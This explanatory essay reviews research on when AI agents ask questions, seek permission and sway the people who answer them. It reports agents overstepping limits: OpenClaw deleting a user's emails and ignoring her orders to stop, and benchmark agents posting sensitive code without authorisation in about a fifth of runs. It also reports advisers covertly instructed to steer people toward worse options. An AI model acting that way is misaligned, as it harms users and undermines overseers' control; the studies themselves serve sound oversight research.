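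A larger study of simple environments suggests that the coin example is not unusual. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than 100 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes, most of them on two different objects in turn. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects in each of 276 combinations, nearly all of them unlike anything in training. The agents chose consistently. When the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. Brown and Young did not measure confidence or let the agents ask, but consistent choices among unfamiliar objects suggest that an agent told to ask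 only when confused may not ask when it should.

Asking can become the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a conversation in which the computer asks the user for unknown values and then works out a sum such as *x* + *y* − 3. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model did well with one or three unknowns, but with none it still tended to ask a question before answering. For example, when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?"

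## Do language-model agents ask when they should, and do the answers help?

Gopher asked "What's 6?" because every example it had seen contained a question. Many language models learn to ask in a similar way. They are trained on dialogues and ask where the assistant in those dialogues would have asked. This is behavioural cloning applied to conversation, so a model can learn to ask questions without learning why the assistant asked them.

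Developers can use reinforcement learning to reward questions that lead to better results. Developers or users can also write an instruction such as "ask before you spend more than $200". The software that connects the model to its tools can stop it before certain actions and show the user a permission prompt.

Only the two kinds of training can tie questions to the model's uncertainty, and only if the training cases reward that connection. With a written instruction, whether the agent asks usually depends on what it is about to do. A permission prompt appears regardless of how sure the model is.

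An agent can also lose its written instructions. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent seems to have lost the instruction when it condensed its record of the session. It began deleting emails and ignored her orders to stop, so she had to run to her computer to stop it. A permission prompt would not have depended on the model's memory.

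### Training a model to ask useful questions

*When and What to Ask* (2026) describes a training method based on checklists. It starts from maths problems and medical exam questions with known answers, and works as follows:

1. The researchers remove information from a question and list what is missing.
2. The model holds a conversation about the incomplete question and then answers it.
3. A judge scores the final answer and records which items on the list the model's questions covered.
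4. Conversations that covered most of the list become positive examples, and the failures show which items the model overlooked.
5. Reinforcement learning rewards each turn of the conversation according to the list.

For a lunch booking, the researchers might delete "she is vegan" and add "asks about diet" to the list. In some training conversations, they instead insert a false claim that the model has to correct.

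Other methods judge the questions differently. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), which concerns programming tasks, a larger model grades a smaller one's questions in four stages. In the first stage, the larger model tries to answer each question from the information already available, and if it can, the question counts as redundant. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures counterfactual information gain, roughly how much an answer adds to what the model would have known without it. The model makes five attempts at each problem and can ask up to three questions per attempt.

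A reward for asking could simply produce more questions, so the length of the conversation matters too. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded both the timing and the content of questions, and the trained models completed more tasks in shorter conversations.

The weak point of such training is the simulated user. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses GPT-4o as the user, gives it the true intent in its instructions, and keeps it unchanged throughout training. The model is therefore trained only with a user who always knows what they want, and not with people who are vague, busy or easily persuaded.

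### Questions that would change the plan

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask about the facts that matter. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent receives a request and some incomplete records. An operator, either a person or a program, has facts about the day that are missing from the records. The agent can ask questions and use a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a mathematically stated problem. The agent is told that its first plan will count, but it can revise the plan twice if the operator rejects it.

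The researchers also used a solver to work out how much each hidden fact matters. A plan's loss, ℓ, is 0 if no plan is better and 1 if nobody could carry it out. In between, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. An agent that has not asked about a fact *h* has to choose a plan *x* that might face either of two situations. The regret of not knowing *h* is the loss of the safest plan in its worse case:

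Δ(*h*) = min<sub>*x*</sub> max[ℓ(*x*; without *h*), ℓ(*x*; with *h*)]

If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. This is a worst-case version of the value of a question to an agent that infers goals.

Not knowing a fact causes zero regret if the fact wouldn't change the best decision, even if it lowers the best possible profit. In one task, the agent chooses a blend of ingredients for sweets. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so asking about it gains nothing. Asking about maltose is worthwhile because its true price changes the best blend.

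Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with "twins", which sound just as important but do not affect the best plan. In one task, an agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. The best plan changes if vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40, but not if vehicle 2 has a similar deadline. An agent that asks about everything learns both facts, while one that thinks about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 first.

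| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Last plan infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the loss came from missing information rather than poor planning.

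The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. On 17 larger tasks, they no longer favoured the important facts over the twins. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task on these but learned only 37% of the important facts. Its average loss was 0.88, compared with 0.07 when it had all the information.

GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. A rejection can replace a question, but only where a failed first plan does no lasting harm.

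The benchmark makes asking harder than it often is at work, because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. Without this rule, the agent could collect every fact with one question. But a helpful dispatcher might well answer such a question, so the results probably exaggerate how much an agent would miss in an ordinary office. Three of the four models also belong to "Flash" lines, which are usually a developer's faster and cheaper models, and each model attempted each task only once.

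### Acting without permission

An agent may have all the facts it needs and still lack permission. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks in a simulated environment. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply that includes sensitive code.

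The researchers tested four models, each with low and high reasoning effort, in three software frameworks. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

The violation rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%). The agents also did not become clearly more careful when more was at stake. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised act would directly harm safety or privacy, the rate was 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, which is not a significant difference overall. An agent that weighed the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of a question should have shown a larger difference. Ordinary pressures in the task led to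 more violations (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted by an attacker (17.6%).

The agents could contact a simulated user at any time, and did so before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Overall, the agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked and 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task.

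This does not prove that asking prevented the violations, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked in easier tasks, or in runs where they were already more cautious. Even if asking caused the whole difference, an agent that asked in every run would still exceed its authority 14.0% of the time, about a quarter less often than now. The simulated user refused every unauthorised action that an agent proposed, so most of the remaining violations probably involved actions the agents had not asked about.

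### How often a deployed agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic trains its models to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reasons for Claude Code to stop were:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% |
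| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that its questions depend at least partly on the difficulty of the task. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Another Claude model classified the reasons for stopping. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may also affect how often it asks.

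Unlike Ask2Decide, these data do not measure which questions were worth asking, so an agent that asked about every twin and missed every important fact could produce the same frequencies.

### When people leave out the correction

Most tests of asking have a program answer in place of a person. To find out how much this matters, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator on 22 of the Ask2Decide tasks. The participants had notes with the hidden facts and sent 321 replies in 79 sessions. Of their replies to wrong plans, 43% rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A language model with the same notes and a simple prompt left out the fact in 7% of such replies.

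Suppose the lunch assistant proposes a steakhouse for the vegan guest. A human would typically reply "No, not there," while the simulated user would add that the guest is vegan. With only the human reply, the assistant might propose another steakhouse.

With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, the choice of operator changed the results in both directions:

| Operator | First plan infeasible | Last plan infeasible |
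|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% |
| Language model with a simple prompt | 48.5% | 6.1% |

The agent's first plans were better with people, but it recovered slightly less often from bad ones. Tang and colleagues then built a simulated operator that imitates the human replies and used it to test the four models. This operator left out the correcting fact 48% of the time.

The participants played dispatchers, reading the facts from notes while a program told them whether each plan would work. The rule against answering general questions may have encouraged them to hold back information. A real dispatcher, who needs the vans to leave on time, has more reason to explain.

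The finding still matters for methods such as DAgger, in which the overseer labels each situation with the right action. If one of ten possible plans is right, naming it rules out the other nine, while rejecting a wrong plan rules out only that plan. A method designed for full corrections may need many more answers than planned if it gets only rejections.

### When the answer comes from the agent

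Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice between approaches it has proposed. A trial Anthropic published in October 2026 suggests that people's answers to such questions can depend heavily on which option the agent prefers.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative with help from Claude Code. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options, and then recommend whether to expand the programme or end it. One decision was whether to measure yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this, and the agent argued honestly for the option it was assigned.

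On the four decisions about method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant. However, the options the agent had favoured on those four decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations correctly, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time.

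The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Many of the analysts probably had no opinion before the agent gave its own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a position also gave way 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them.

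The trial is limited because it used only one task, its analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The agent also had instructions to favour one side, but even without an assigned side it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts used it, their agreement with one another could come largely from the model.

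Following the agent may have been reasonable, since both options were defensible and its help was valuable. According to a Chinese report on the trial, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who knows that the agent makes fewer coding errors may reasonably trust it on matters of judgement too, although skill at coding does not make its preferences right.

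People also follow an agent towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisers raised the odds of people preferring that option roughly five to eight times, and most participants still called them helpful. Kosoy's guarantee for agents that delegate to a person assumes the agent can avoid corrupting that person in this way.

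### Do people get tired of approving?

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they start approving them without proper thought. It would make each additional question less useful and could make the answers to important questions less reliable.

The closest evidence from deployed agents is indirect. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

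Fatigue and growing trust are both possible explanations. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching for problems. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. To measure fatigue directly, researchers would have to insert requests that users ought to refuse and see whether users catch fewer of them as the number of requests grows. Neither Anthropic's data nor the study of exceeded authority includes such a test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user never gets tired of confirming.

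There is some evidence that people check less when they delegate more. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an agent to take a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often divided the work into parts and examined the agent's output, though they finished less. The study was small and did not randomly assign how much people delegated, so it cannot show that delegation caused the errors.

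Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time, because extended use of automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it. They want developers to design agents around the needs of their overseers. If they are right, the overseer of an agent that asks less as it learns may be less able to answer when a hard case comes up.

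### What an answer is worth as evidence

Many methods for learning from a person assume that her answers reflect her true preferences, apart from occasional random errors. The trial suggests a different kind of error, in which her answers lean towards whatever the agent proposed.

Suppose the lunch assistant has no idea whether the manager prefers the café or the noodle bar. It argues for the café and asks her to confirm. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 7% of the time when it agreed. A manager who behaves like them would say yes 93% of the time when she prefers the café and 60% of the time when she prefers the noodle bar.

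By Bayes' rule, a yes should raise the probability that she prefers the café from 50% to only 61%. An assistant that assumes she answers wrongly at random one time in ten would raise it to 90%, which should take about five independent yeses. A no is stronger evidence, because it lowers the probability to 15%. These figures are only an illustration, since the manager's choice of lunch may be less easily swayed than a choice of statistical method.

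Leading questions are also less useful to the agent. In the tasting-menu example, with a 30% chance that the manager is close to her spending limit, ordering at once was worth 1 point and asking first was worth 6. If the assistant recommends the menu when it asks, and she defers to the recommendation at the same rates, asking is worth only 1.9 points. An assistant that assumes her answers are reliable would still value asking at 6 points.

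Imitators are also vulnerable to an overseer who tends to accept proposals. The pessimistic imitator's guarantees assume that she answers a query by doing what she would normally do. If she accepts the imitator's proposals instead, it records them as her choices and becomes more confident in them. This resembles the self-delusion of a model that treats its own actions as evidence, except that here a person accepts the proposals first. The imitator avoids this problem if it asks "What would you do?" without suggesting an answer.

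An agent could learn how strongly its suggestions influence a person and adjust for this. Methods that correct an adviser's predictable errors do something similar, but they depend on learning the right answer afterwards, and nobody can observe what the manager would have preferred if the assistant had made no suggestion. Designers could instead copy the trial and randomly vary which option the agent favours on minor questions. Comparing the answers would show how much the agent's suggestions influence them, although people might object to random recommendations.

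According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for every option, or ask for the person's view before offering their own. Their trial tested neither remedy. Both require more effort from the person, who has to read an argument for each option or form an opinion without help, and that effort could add to approval fatigue. Asking first also works best when the person already has a preference. If she has none, the way the agent presents the options may help create the preference it is trying to learn.
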